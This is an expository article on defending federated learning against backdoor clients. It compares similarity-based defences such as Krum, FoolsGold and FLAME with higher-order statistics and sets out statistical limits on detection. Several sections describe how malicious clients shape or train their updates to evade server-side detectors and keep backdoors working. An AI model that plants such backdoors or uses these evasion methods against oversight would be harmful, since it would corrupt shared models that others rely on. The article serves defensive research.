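# Detecting disguised backdoor clients in federated learning with statistics beyond update similarity

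## Federated learning, backdoors and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices or organisations, without gathering the data in one place. A central server keeps the shared model. The participants, or clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training a keyboard model or an image classifier, but much of it is private. Hospitals now train image models together this way.

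Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what they trained on, so a client can teach the shared model unwanted behaviour. The usual worry is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output when an input carries a certain mark. Many defences try to identify malicious clients by comparing the model updates they return with one another, but attackers have found ways to pass that comparison. Researchers have therefore looked for other statistics in the same updates.

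### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks $m$ clients at random and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) written $w_t$. Each chosen client takes a small batch of its own examples, works out which way each parameter should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves the parameters a little, and carries on through its data for one or more passes. It ends up with a local model $w_i$. The difference $\Delta_i = w_i - w_t$ is the client's update. Some systems have the client send the whole local model instead, but the server can subtract $w_t$ itself, so it ends up with the same information. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the global model:

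$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how much of the average the server applies. When $\eta = 1$, the server applies the full average.

If nine of ten clients send an update of +0.10 for a parameter at 2.00 and the tenth sends +0.50, the mean update is 0.14. The parameter moves to 2.14 instead of the 2.10 it would have reached if the tenth client had agreed with the rest. The tenth client's deviation of 0.40 moved the mean by 0.04. In general, one client among $m$ moves the mean by $1/m$ of its own deviation, so an attacker who wants a large shift needs a large deviation, several clients, or many rounds.

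McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the number of examples it held. This is reasonable when clients are honest, but the server cannot check the numbers they report. If the tenth client claims 4,500 examples while the other nine have 500 each, its weight becomes one half and the mean rises to 0.30. For this reason Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, give every update equal weight, and so do Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. Dao and colleagues also found that some published experiments still use the weighted mean as their baseline.

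A typical experiment is small. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and divides its training images among 100 clients. Ten clients take part in each of 200 rounds, and the model has about 270,000 parameters, so the server receives ten lists of about 270,000 numbers every round. Even the lists from honest clients differ from one another, partly because the clients hold different images and partly because each honest client draws its own learning rate and number of passes over its data, as real devices might.

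### Backdoors and how papers score them

A backdoor's trigger is the feature of the input that activates it. The trigger can be a pattern added to the input, such as a small square of bright pixels in the corner of an image, or something already in the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels all purple cars as birds. The paper calls this a semantic backdoor, and it works without anyone altering the image at test time.

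Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. Subramanian and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the attacker's target class, because a clean model would give most of them that label even without a trigger. If the target is "bird", this excludes a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. Papers also differ on when to measure and what counts as success. Krauß and Dmitrienko call the metric backdoor accuracy and count an attack as successful if the global model's backdoor accuracy is above 60%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a backdoor as successful if it works well for a single round, since a vulnerability is dangerous even if it is fixed later. Subramanian and colleagues average over the last 100 rounds, which could hide such a brief success.

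Main-task accuracy is the global model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. The attacker also wants it to be high, because nobody deploys a visibly broken model, so a high score is no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

A third measure of a defence that discards suspicious updates is its false positive rate, the share of honest updates it rejects. This matters because a defence that rejected every update would reduce the attack success rate to zero but also stop the training. Subramanian and colleagues report false positive rates between 4% and 24% for their defence, FedMAST, across six attacks. With nine honest clients in a round, a 15% rate means the server rejects an average of 1.35 honest updates per round.

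### Clients whose data differ

Clients in federated learning hold data with different distributions; one person photographs dogs, for example, and another photographs receipts. Such data are called non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed. If examples were instead assigned to clients at random, each client's data would be a small representative sample of the whole, and honest updates would tend to point in the same direction. Non-IID data are the main difficulty in detecting malicious clients by their unusual updates, because an honest client with unusual data also sends an unusual update.

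Experimenters simulate the differences with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a way of drawing random shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class shares as

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the overall mix of classes and $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. As $\alpha$ grows very large every client gets the overall mix. As it approaches zero each client holds a single class.

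A small $\alpha$ means that clients differ a lot, but papers define $\alpha$ differently, so their values are not directly comparable. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws the class shares from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, where $\mathbf{1}_K$ is a list of $K$ ones, so $\alpha$ applies to each class separately. Hsu and colleagues divide $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten equally common classes, each gets only $\alpha/10$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the share of each of these ten classes, which averages 10%, has a standard deviation across clients of about 24 percentage points under Hsu and colleagues' convention and about 12 under the other. Dao and colleagues list values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the backdoor literature, and comparing two false positive rates requires knowing both the value and the convention.

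Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that defences had often faced clients whose data were lopsided in similar ways, so honest updates still resembled one another. In the harder case, which they call inter-client non-IID, the distributions also differ across clients, and some classes may be missing.

### What the attacker controls, and what each side knows

The usual threat model gives the attacker complete control of a few clients and nothing else. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses the malicious client's training data and training procedure, can edit the resulting model by hand before sending it, and can change all of this from round to round. Malicious clients may also work together. The attacker cannot alter the server's averaging or the training of honest clients.

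Papers agree much less about what the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the other clients nor the server's aggregation rule. Krauß and Dmitrienko's attacker knows the server's code, including the defence. Subramanian and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how their defence is built but not the current honest updates, the thresholds or the stored history. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume the strongest attacker of the four in *Hammer and Anvil*, one who sees every honest update of the round before sending its own, which no ordinary client could do. They justify this with an argument from cryptography that a defence that holds against this attacker also holds against every weaker one. Under that assumption they broke 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. A defence that fails such a test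 may still be useful against real attackers, but its designers can no longer claim that it is safe in general. An attacker who knows the defence and shapes the update to pass it is called an adaptive attacker.

The server knows the global model it sent out and sees each client's update separately, but it does not see training data. Most defences don't require the server to have trusted data of its own, although Fenaux and colleagues allow it 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set. Access to separate updates assumes that the system does not use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their sum.

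Nearly all of this work also assumes that most clients are honest, which means that at most $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor$ of $n$ clients are malicious, or nine out of 20. The reason is that if more than half of a set of values come from honest clients, the median must lie within the range of the honest values, however extreme the others are. Without an honest majority, a server that sees two groups of updates has no basis for deciding which is normal.

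*SCRUB-FL* (2026) and *FedSurrogate* (2026) assume an honest majority among all clients, while *FAROS* (2026) assumes one among the clients selected for the round. The difference matters because an honest majority overall does not guarantee one in every round. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, malicious clients make up half or more of the draw in about 36% of rounds. With 10 malicious clients in 100, the share that Dao and colleagues use, this happens about once in 1,500 rounds. *MARS* (2025) allows a malicious majority.

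*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), which deals with attacks meant to degrade the model generally, argues that the literature assumes percentages of compromised clients that would not occur in production systems. A low percentage offers only limited protection against backdoors. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight malicious clients to reach 50% backdoor accuracy when those clients could manipulate their updates directly, compared with 400 when they only trained on poisoned data.

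### Four kinds of measurement

A server that has received ten updates can measure a relation between two of them, a property of a single update, a property of the whole set of clients, or a change from round to round.

The familiar approach is to compare updates in pairs. The server computes the angle or distance between each pair, which gives 45 comparisons for ten clients, and looks for clients whose updates are far from the rest or suspiciously close to each other. A careful attacker can prepare for these comparisons.

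Some statistics can be computed from a single client's update, without comparing it to other clients' updates. Examples are the update's length, its largest single change, and the number of parameters that increased. Krauß and Dmitrienko use six such statistics, computed for the whole model and again for each layer. Two of them, a distance and an angle, are measured relative to the global model the client started from, not to another client's update.

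An update can also be described by its moments, which summarize how its parameter values are distributed around their mean. Variance averages the squared deviations, so it is a second-order statistic. Strictly, "higher-order" statistics start at the third power, with skewness, which measures asymmetry. Kurtosis uses the fourth power and measures the weight of the tails. These can distinguish updates that have the same mean, variance and length. For example, an update with five values of +1 and five of −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, as does an update of the same length with two values of +2 and eight of −0.5. But the first has skewness 0 and kurtosis 1, while the second has skewness 1.5 and kurtosis 3.25. Of the 22 structural features in FedMAST, three are the skewness or kurtosis of a layer, and a fourth multiplies a kurtosis by a ratio of lengths. The rest are lower-order statistics or other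 types of features, such as quantities taken from singular values.

On its own a kurtosis of 6 means little, because what is normal depends on the model and the stage of training. That is where the whole set of clients comes in. Subramanian and colleagues convert each feature to a robust z-score, the distance from the median divided by the scaled median absolute deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}(x)}$$

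MAD is the median of the absolute distances from the median, and multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation when the data are normal. If the ten kurtoses have a median of 3.5 and a MAD of 0.3, a client at 6.0 scores about 5.6, which is far from the rest. A test on the whole set of values can also show that something is wrong before identifying the client responsible. Krauß and Dmitrienko split the clients' values at the median and test whether the distances from it follow the same distribution on both sides. If the distributions differ, and only then, the defence sorts the clients into two groups and rejects the smaller one.

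To detect changes over rounds, the server must keep a history of each client. FLDetector, an earlier defence that Krauß and Dmitrienko discuss, predicts each client's next update from its past ones and measures how far the real update departs from the prediction. FedMAST adds up small shifts in the same direction each time a client returns, so a drift too weak to notice in one round may show after several. This works only if the client returns and the server can recognise it, at least by a stable pseudonym. With 100 clients and ten per round, a client returns every tenth round on average, and the five appearances that FedMAST requires before acting on this drift take about 50 rounds. The Reddit task in Dao and colleagues' benchmark has 83,293 clients and 100 per round, which means a given client appears about once in 833 rounds. Because the attack lasts 300 rounds, most clients never appear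 during it and a per-client history contains almost no data to use.

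## What pairwise similarity measures and what it misses

To compare two updates, a server reduces them to a single number. Most defences use one of two. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the updates, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_{ij} = \|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\| \qquad\qquad \cos_{ij} = \frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

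The inner product $\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j$ multiplies the two updates parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The length $\|\Delta_i\|$ is the square root of an update's inner product with itself. The cosine is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some papers use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine.

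Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree. The updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 but are 5 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96 but are only 1.4 apart. A client that multiplies its update by ten changes its distance from the other updates without changing its cosine similarity to them.

Cosine similarity depends on whether the server compares updates or whole local models, while Euclidean distance is the same for both because the shared starting point cancels. If the global model is (100, 100) and two clients send updates of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the updates have a cosine of −1, but the local models (101, 100) and (99, 100) have a cosine of 0.99995. The server should therefore compare updates when using cosine similarity to detect disagreement between clients.

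### Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposes Krum for distributed training in which some machines may send arbitrary values. The server aims to pick an update close to the others. Adding up an update's distances to all the others is unsafe, because a few extreme malicious updates can shift the centre of the set towards another malicious update. Krum therefore scores each client by the sum of the squared distances from its update to the $n-f-2$ nearest others, where $n$ is the number of clients and at most $f$ are malicious. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

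Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output points, on average, roughly the way an honest update would, provided that $2f+2<n$ and

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$$

Here $g$ is the mean honest update, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma$ the typical deviation of an honest update per parameter, and $\eta$ a factor that depends on the number of clients. With ten clients, one of them malicious, $\eta$ is about 4.8. The mean honest update must then be at least 4.8 times as long as the typical deviation from it, so two honest updates would have a cosine of about 0.96 or more. Updates from clients with different data are unlikely to be that similar. The proof also concerns whether training converges, and a model can converge with a backdoor in it.

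FoolsGold, introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), starts from the opposite assumption. It considers an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils. Because the sybils share one goal, their updates should resemble one another more than those of honest clients, who each have their own data. The server sums each client's updates over the rounds and finds the highest cosine similarity between that sum and any other client's. The client's weight is one minus this value. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes them towards 0 or 1. A correction protects honest clients who happen to resemble a sybil. For neural networks, the comparison uses only the final layer, whose parameters act directly on the output.

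FoolsGold does not need most clients to be honest. In one test on handwritten digits, it withstood 990 sybils with only ten honest clients. But it needs at least two malicious clients to work, since a lone attacker has no accomplice with similar updates, and Fung and colleagues found that it performed worst in that case. They suggested running it together with Multi-Krum, and on the same digits the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five sybils at the same time.

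*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) goes back to treating malicious clients as outliers. The server computes all pairwise cosine distances and passes them to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points by density and labels the rest as outliers. The accepted cluster must contain more than half of the clients. The server then shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median length, averages the results and adds random noise to the global model. Nguyen and colleagues concede that an attacker can control both the angle and the length of an update, so the clustering is only meant to catch the most damaging updates, and the noise is meant to remove what remains. They prove that it does so for linear models and rely on experiments for deep networks.

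A small example shows how much the two assumptions differ. Suppose ten clients send updates of length 1. Three have cosines of 0.9 with one another, and every other pair has a cosine of 0.3. For updates of length 1 the squared distance is $2(1-\cos)$, so it is 0.2 within the group of three and 1.4 elsewhere. With $f=3$, which Krum's bound allows, each client's score is the sum of its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. A member of the group scores $2\times0.2+3\times1.4=4.6$ and everyone else scores 7.0, so Krum selects an update from the group. FoolsGold gives the same three clients a weight of zero. Krum has therefore installed the backdoor if the three are sybils, and FoolsGold has discarded honest updates if they are hospitals with similar patients. The cosines are identical in both cases, so choosing between the two rules requires an assumption about which case applies.

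### What the table of inner products leaves out

All these calculations draw on the same information. Put the inner products of ten updates into a table with ten rows and ten columns. The diagonal holds the squared lengths, the cosines follow from the formula above, and the distances follow from

$$\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2 = \|\Delta_i\|^2+\|\Delta_j\|^2-2\,\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j$$

*FLAIRS* (2023), a hardware implementation of FLAME, computes cosine distances from the updates' inner products and lengths. The table of inner products for ten updates is symmetric, so it has 55 different entries. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 270,000 parameters, the ten updates contain 2.7 million numbers.

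Now apply one and the same rotation $Q$ to every update. Because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity,

$$(Q\Delta_i)\cdot(Q\Delta_j) = \Delta_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,\Delta_j = \Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j$$

and the table stays the same. So does every decision that depends only on the table.

Two clients training a model with four parameters might send the updates (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), which each have length 2 and have an inner product of 0. The updates (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) have the same lengths and inner product, so a rotation or reflection turns one pair into the other. A server that looks only at lengths, distances and angles therefore cannot distinguish the pairs, even though each client changed one parameter in the first pair and all four by half as much in the second.

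Reordering the parameters in the same way in every update doesn't change the table either. If the first two parameters belong to an early layer and the last two to the output layer, swapping the halves of every update swaps the two layers' changes. This would greatly alter the output of a real neural network, which depends on which parameters change. In principle, then, a harmless set of updates and a backdoored one can have the same table, and no rule based on the table alone can classify both correctly.

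Similarity is still useful, since many attacks do alter the lengths of updates and the angles between them. The argument against it is also weaker if the server treats some parameters differently from others. For example, a separate similarity table for each layer shows which layer is unusual, though not how the change is spread within it. FoolsGold similarly uses only the final layer, and Fung and colleagues tested the effect of such a choice. They had sybils disguise their similarity by changing parameters that had little influence on the output. The attack succeeded when the server computed cosines over all parameters, but its success rate fell almost to zero when the server used only the most influential tenth or fewer. At one hundredth, honest clients also began to look like sybils, and accuracy fell.

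Some defences compress the updates before comparing them. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the clients' models differ most. The stated reason is that cosine similarity becomes less reliable in high-dimensional spaces. Compression may reduce noise, but it does not recover the missing information, because each client's position along those directions can also be computed from a table of inner products.

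### Small changes in large models

Even a change that affects the table may barely alter it. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters. Suppose an honest update changes each of them by about 0.001, giving it a squared length of 11. A malicious client sends a similar update but changes 1,000 parameters by a further 0.01 each, ten times the usual amount. This adds only 0.1 to the squared length. The update becomes 0.45% longer, and a cosine of 0.500 with another client's update would fall to 0.498, a change far smaller than the ordinary differences between clients.

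In the model with 270,000 parameters, the same 1,000 changes would be easier to see. The squared length would rise from 0.27 to 0.37, and the cosine would fall from 0.50 to about 0.43. In a larger model, the same concentrated change has a smaller relative effect on the sum over all parameters. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ in Krum's condition reflects the same effect, since small deviations among honest updates add up over many parameters and leave room for a hostile one. Only experiments can show whether changing so few parameters is enough for a working backdoor.

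### Training an update to pass the comparison

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a malicious client can train its model to evade detection. They gave the client a training objective that rewards accuracy on both ordinary and triggered inputs and penalises whatever the server's detector would flag as anomalous. The resulting models passed detectors based on the cosine similarity between a submitted model and the global model.

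Length and angle are easy to match because they constrain the update so little. If the attacker wants an update with a given length and given inner products with nine honest updates, its 270,000 numbers must satisfy only ten conditions, which leaves almost all of the freedom to shape it. The attacker normally cannot see the honest updates, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it can estimate the relevant distances from a model it trains on clean data.

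Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested a similar idea against a server that checks whether a client's range of distances to the others is unusual. They aimed to have chosen images misclassified, without using a trigger. An attack that only enlarged the malicious update was detectable in every round, but once they included the server's checks in the training objective, the attack avoided detection in almost all rounds. They also tried Krum with one malicious client among ten, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with about four expected from random selection. One attacker in ten is well within the number Krum is meant to tolerate, and the clients' data were identically distributed, which should have made the outlier easier to find.

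### The 2023 comparison

The paper on MESAS, a defence that uses several statistics at once, shows most clearly that a similarity filter can be worse than no filter. Krauß and Dmitrienko trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. Each client had 2,560 images, split equally among the classes, and the malicious clients put a pixel trigger on 10% of theirs. The global model had already gone through 50 rounds of honest training. The table gives the attack success rate after aggregation, in percent, for this setting and four variations.

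| | Attack not adapted | Euclidean distance matched to honest models | Final layer matched to honest models | Scaled updates, one main class per client | Randomly different client data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.94 | 83.74 | 63.54 | 63.66 | 77.37 |
| Krum | 83.53 | 89.90 | 93.14 | 5.27 | 89.07 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.05 | 95.80 | 93.83 | 13.11 | 89.55 |
| FLAME | 79.17 | 84.53 | 88.80 | 50.34 | 79.17 |
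| FoolsGold | 1.85 | 1.85 | 63.54 | 47.00 | 76.03 |

Krum and FLAME nearly doubled the success rate of the unadapted attack because the server averages whatever updates the filter leaves. Without a filter, nine of 20 updates are malicious, or 45% of the average. If a filter removes five honest updates and no malicious ones, the malicious share rises to 60%. Krum keeps only one update, so the share is either zero or 100%. Krauß and Dmitrienko also averaged the nine malicious updates alone and measured a success rate of 83.00%, almost the same as with Krum and Multi-Krum. Averaging only the honest updates gave 1.85%, the same as FoolsGold.

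FLAME accepts only a cluster of at least 11 clients here, and nine clients were malicious, so the accepted cluster must have included at least two honest ones. If it contained all nine malicious clients and only two honest ones, the malicious share would be 82%. The published figures don't include the cluster's actual membership, but a simpler defence that also clustered the cosine distances rejected every honest update.

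Fung and colleagues had already noticed Multi-Krum selecting malicious updates over honest ones. Malicious clients work towards the same goal, so their updates can lie closer together than those of honest clients, and a method that selects the tightest group will then choose them. This happens in the ten-client example above, and it also explains why FoolsGold did so well in the same test.

Nine malicious clients are, however, more than Krum's theory covers. It requires $2f+2<n$, which allows at most eight when $n=20$. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee for a slightly modified version of Krum. This guarantee holds whenever fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but the error it allows, relative to the spread of the honest updates, grows with the factor $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$. With 20 clients, the factor is 6.75 for two malicious clients and 33 for nine, so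 the guarantee is weak for this test. The one client above Krum's limit does not explain the result by itself. With $f=8$, each score would count ten neighbours instead of nine, and a close-knit malicious group would still have most of the advantage.

FoolsGold stopped working when the malicious clients poisoned 30% of their images and kept the final layer like that of an honestly trained model. The attack's success rate rose to 63.54%, exactly the rate without any defence. The additional poisoned data did not cause the rise, since FoolsGold still held the rate at 1.85% when the attackers changed only that. FoolsGold examines only the final layer, and the attack removed the evidence from it. Matching the Euclidean distance instead had no effect on FoolsGold, though it helped the attackers against Krum and Multi-Krum. It also lowered main-task accuracy without a defence to 49.18%, compared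 with 63.57% for the average of the honest updates.

FoolsGold also failed without such adaptation when every client had a random mix of classes, probably because the malicious clients then had different data too and no longer resembled one another. Fung and colleagues had found an attack success rate below 1% across many data distributions, but their sybils shared the same target and kind of poisoned data.

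Similarity defences can catch attacks that show in distances or angles. Krum reduced the success rate of scaled updates to 5.27%, although it also lowered main-task accuracy by 14 points. Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold each reduced the success rate of a label-flipping attack, which changes the final layer drastically, from 49.20% without a defence to below 3%. Krauß and Dmitrienko were proposing a competing defence and chose a number of malicious clients close to the maximum.

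### The 2026 baselines

More recent attacks were designed with these defences in mind, and the FedMAST paper gives figures for several of them with fewer malicious clients. Subramanian and colleagues paired each attack with defences they considered relevant, using the setting with ten CIFAR-10 clients per round. Four of their attacks met a defence that selects clients by similarity or direction:

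- BC-Layers concentrates the poisoning in the layers that matter most for the backdoor.
- LGA, short for layer-wise gradient alignment, matches the direction of honest updates in each layer.
- DBA divides the trigger among several clients, each of which trains on a part of it.
- 3DFed gives malicious clients different roles and includes decoys.

Besides Multi-Krum and FLAME, the comparison includes AlignIns, a 2025 defence that inspects the direction of updates. All figures below are percentages. The malicious share is approximate because it is calculated here from the average acceptance rates.

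| Defence | Attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Malicious share before and after filtering | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | BC-Layers | 57.00 | 50.78 | 10 → 11 | 99.97 |
| AlignIns | LGA | 53.83 | 65.21 | 30 → 40 | 100.00 |
| FLAME | LGA | 50.29 | 26.16 | 30 → 23 | 94.69 |
| AlignIns | DBA | 18.88 | 54.00 | 40 → 21 | 90.17 |
| FLAME | DBA | 15.75 | 18.08 | 40 → 11 | 89.52 |
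| AlignIns | 3DFed | 28.07 | 51.78 | 30 → 20 | 99.01 |
| FLAME | 3DFed | 20.27 | 19.23 | 30 → 10 | 85.34 |

Exceeding Krum's bound can't explain the Multi-Krum result, because only one client in ten was malicious, well within the limit. The rates imply that Multi-Krum kept about five updates per round, so a random choice would have accepted the malicious client half the time. Multi-Krum accepted it slightly more often than that. Its main-task accuracy was 82.89%, compared with 94.46% for FedMAST under the same attack.

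FLAME did much better at selecting clients. It removed 84% of the malicious updates in the DBA attack and 80% in the 3DFed attack, but the backdoor still worked on more than 85% of triggered images. Over 200 rounds, a filter that lets through one in six malicious updates gives the attacker many opportunities. The 3DFed result varied widely from round to round, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The LGA result is closer to what we would expect from the rotation argument. That attack aligns its updates with the honest directions, and FLAME accepted half of the malicious updates.

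Subramanian and colleagues also built an attack called CovertLayers to test their own defence. It extends BC-Layers by making an update's length, direction and distribution across layers look more ordinary. Over the last 100 rounds, it succeeded on 99.76% of triggered images with plain averaging, 99.77% with Multi-Krum and 98.70% with AlignIns. With FLAME it succeeded on only 26.23%, even though FLAME accepted 40.62% of the malicious updates, a far larger proportion than in the DBA attack. The acceptance rate therefore does not reliably show whether a backdoor survives. Part of the difference is probably because FLAME also shortens long updates and adds noise, which limits the effect of malicious updates that pass the similarity check.

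## What it means for a malicious client to be indistinguishable

An update that passes a similarity check may still be distinguishable from an honest one, and "indistinguishable" has several meanings. In *MARS* it describes malicious updates that overlap with honest ones in a two-dimensional plot. Cryptographers use it only for things that no efficient algorithm can tell apart, which is a far stronger claim. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) object that experimental work on backdoors mostly uses "undetectable" colloquially, which invites a cat-and-mouse game between attacks and defences. The table separates five senses and lists the evidence that a server could still use under each.

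| Sense | What looks honest | What may still give the client away |
|---|---|---|
| Close under one metric | One number, such as length or average cosine | Any statistic that this number does not determine |
| Inside the honest spread on each coordinate | The value of every parameter, taken separately | Sums over many parameters, counts of signs, correlations between parameters |
| Same distribution for each update alone | Every property of a single update, including its moments and spectrum | Relations between clients, and between rounds |
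| Same joint distribution for all updates | Everything the server receives | Nothing in the updates |
| Impossible to tell apart with feasible computation | Everything that an efficient algorithm can calculate | Only calculations too slow to carry out |

If all updates together have the honest joint distribution, each update alone has the honest distribution too, but the converse is false. Computational indistinguishability allows the distributions to differ, as long as nobody can detect the difference in a reasonable time.

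### Matching one number, or every range

An experiment in *MARS* had 20 clients, four of which ran the 3DFed attack. The malicious updates could be shorter than honest ones, so a limit on length did not affect them. Their cosine similarity to honest updates was about −0.08, which is unremarkable because honest pairs ranged from −0.54 to 0.77. But if a malicious client's cosines all lie near −0.08 while an honest client's vary widely, the spread of the cosines might identify the malicious client even though each value is ordinary.

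A simple attack can produce an update with a small norm. In an experiment in *Coward* (2025), a single malicious client used a pixel trigger, and its update had a slightly smaller norm than most honest clients' updates.

Other defences treat each parameter separately. Trimmed-Mean discards the largest and smallest of the clients' values for a parameter and averages the rest, while Median takes the middle value. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that keeps malicious values within certain ranges so that such rules do not remove their effect. An update can stay within every range and still be unusual as a whole. If two parameters always rise or fall together in honest updates, an update that raises one and lowers the other is unlike any of them, even if each value is common on its own.

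Shifts too small to notice in one parameter can still be detectable across many. Suppose the honest values of 270,000 parameters are independent and normally distributed, and a malicious client shifts every value up by half a standard deviation. About 69% of its values would then lie above the honest mean, compared with 50% for an honest client, and chance moves that share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

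If the client shifted half of the parameters up and half down, the share would stay at 50%, but the squared distance from the honest mean, which normally varies by about 0.3%, would rise by 25%. Real differences would be less clear because real parameters do not vary independently and the server has to estimate the honest means from a few updates.

### The limit for any test

A test takes some evidence about a client and answers "honest" or "malicious". Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the evidence for an honest client and $P_1$ the distribution for a malicious one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

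$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\sup_B |P_0(B)-P_1(B)|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a test could separate them without error.

Let $R$ be the set of observations for which the test answers "malicious". The false positive rate is $P_0(R)$, and the miss rate, the share of malicious updates that the test accepts, is $1-P_1(R)$. Adding them gives

$$P_0(R)+1-P_1(R)=1-\big(P_1(R)-P_0(R)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

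The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connect this bound to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A test reaches the bound by returning "malicious" exactly when the evidence is more likely under $P_1$ than under $P_0$. A server that accepts every update or rejects every update has error probabilities that sum to 1, so when the total variation distance is 0, no test does better than ignoring the evidence.

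The bound covers every statistic, because comparing a statistic with a threshold is one way to choose $R$. Kurtosis or a spectral statistic can capture information in the updates that cosine similarity discards, but it cannot add new information.

Fenaux and colleagues treat a malicious update as the result of ordinary training on a client's data plus backdoored samples, and they measure an attack's strength by its expected distance from honest updates. An attack that is weak by this measure can still be easy to detect, because total variation distance depends on how much the distributions of honest and malicious updates overlap. If honest clients always sent 2.000 for some parameter and malicious clients always sent 2.001, the updates would be very close, but the total variation distance would be 1.

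### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose a statistic has a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution, with mean 0 for honest clients and 0.5 for malicious ones. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, the total variation distance is

$$2\Phi(0.25)-1\approx 0.197$$

so the two error rates add up to at least 0.80. The test that reaches this bound puts its threshold halfway between the means and makes each error 40% of the time. A server that wants to reject only 5% of honest updates must move the threshold to 1.64, where it misses 87% of malicious ones.

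The server can do better if it sees the same client again. Averaging the statistic over $n$ independent rounds leaves the shift at 0.5 but reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt n$. The lowest possible sum of the error rates becomes

$$1-\mathrm{TV}_n = 2\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n}{4}\right)$$

After 25 rounds this is about 0.21, or 10.6% for each error. Even this is not very good when most clients are honest. With ten malicious clients among 100, the test would catch about nine of them but also reject nine or ten honest clients. If the server picks ten of the 100 clients at random each round, a client also needs about 250 rounds on average to appear 25 times.

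The calculation also assumes that a client's deviations are independent across rounds, which is probably false because an honest client trains on the same unusual data each time. Suppose half of the variance comes from a fixed difference between clients and half is new in every round. Averaging reduces only the new half, so after 25 rounds the sum of the errors is at least 0.73 instead of 0.21, and more rounds cannot bring it below 0.72.

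The attacker can also break the assumption on purpose. As *MARS* explains, 3DFed checks whether the server accepted its earlier updates and adjusts the next ones, so its behaviour in one round depends on earlier rounds.

Random noise makes the test harder. If clients add enough noise to double the standard deviation, a shift of 0.5 is a quarter of a standard deviation, and the one-round limit rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that noise added for privacy masks the statistical traces that defences rely on.

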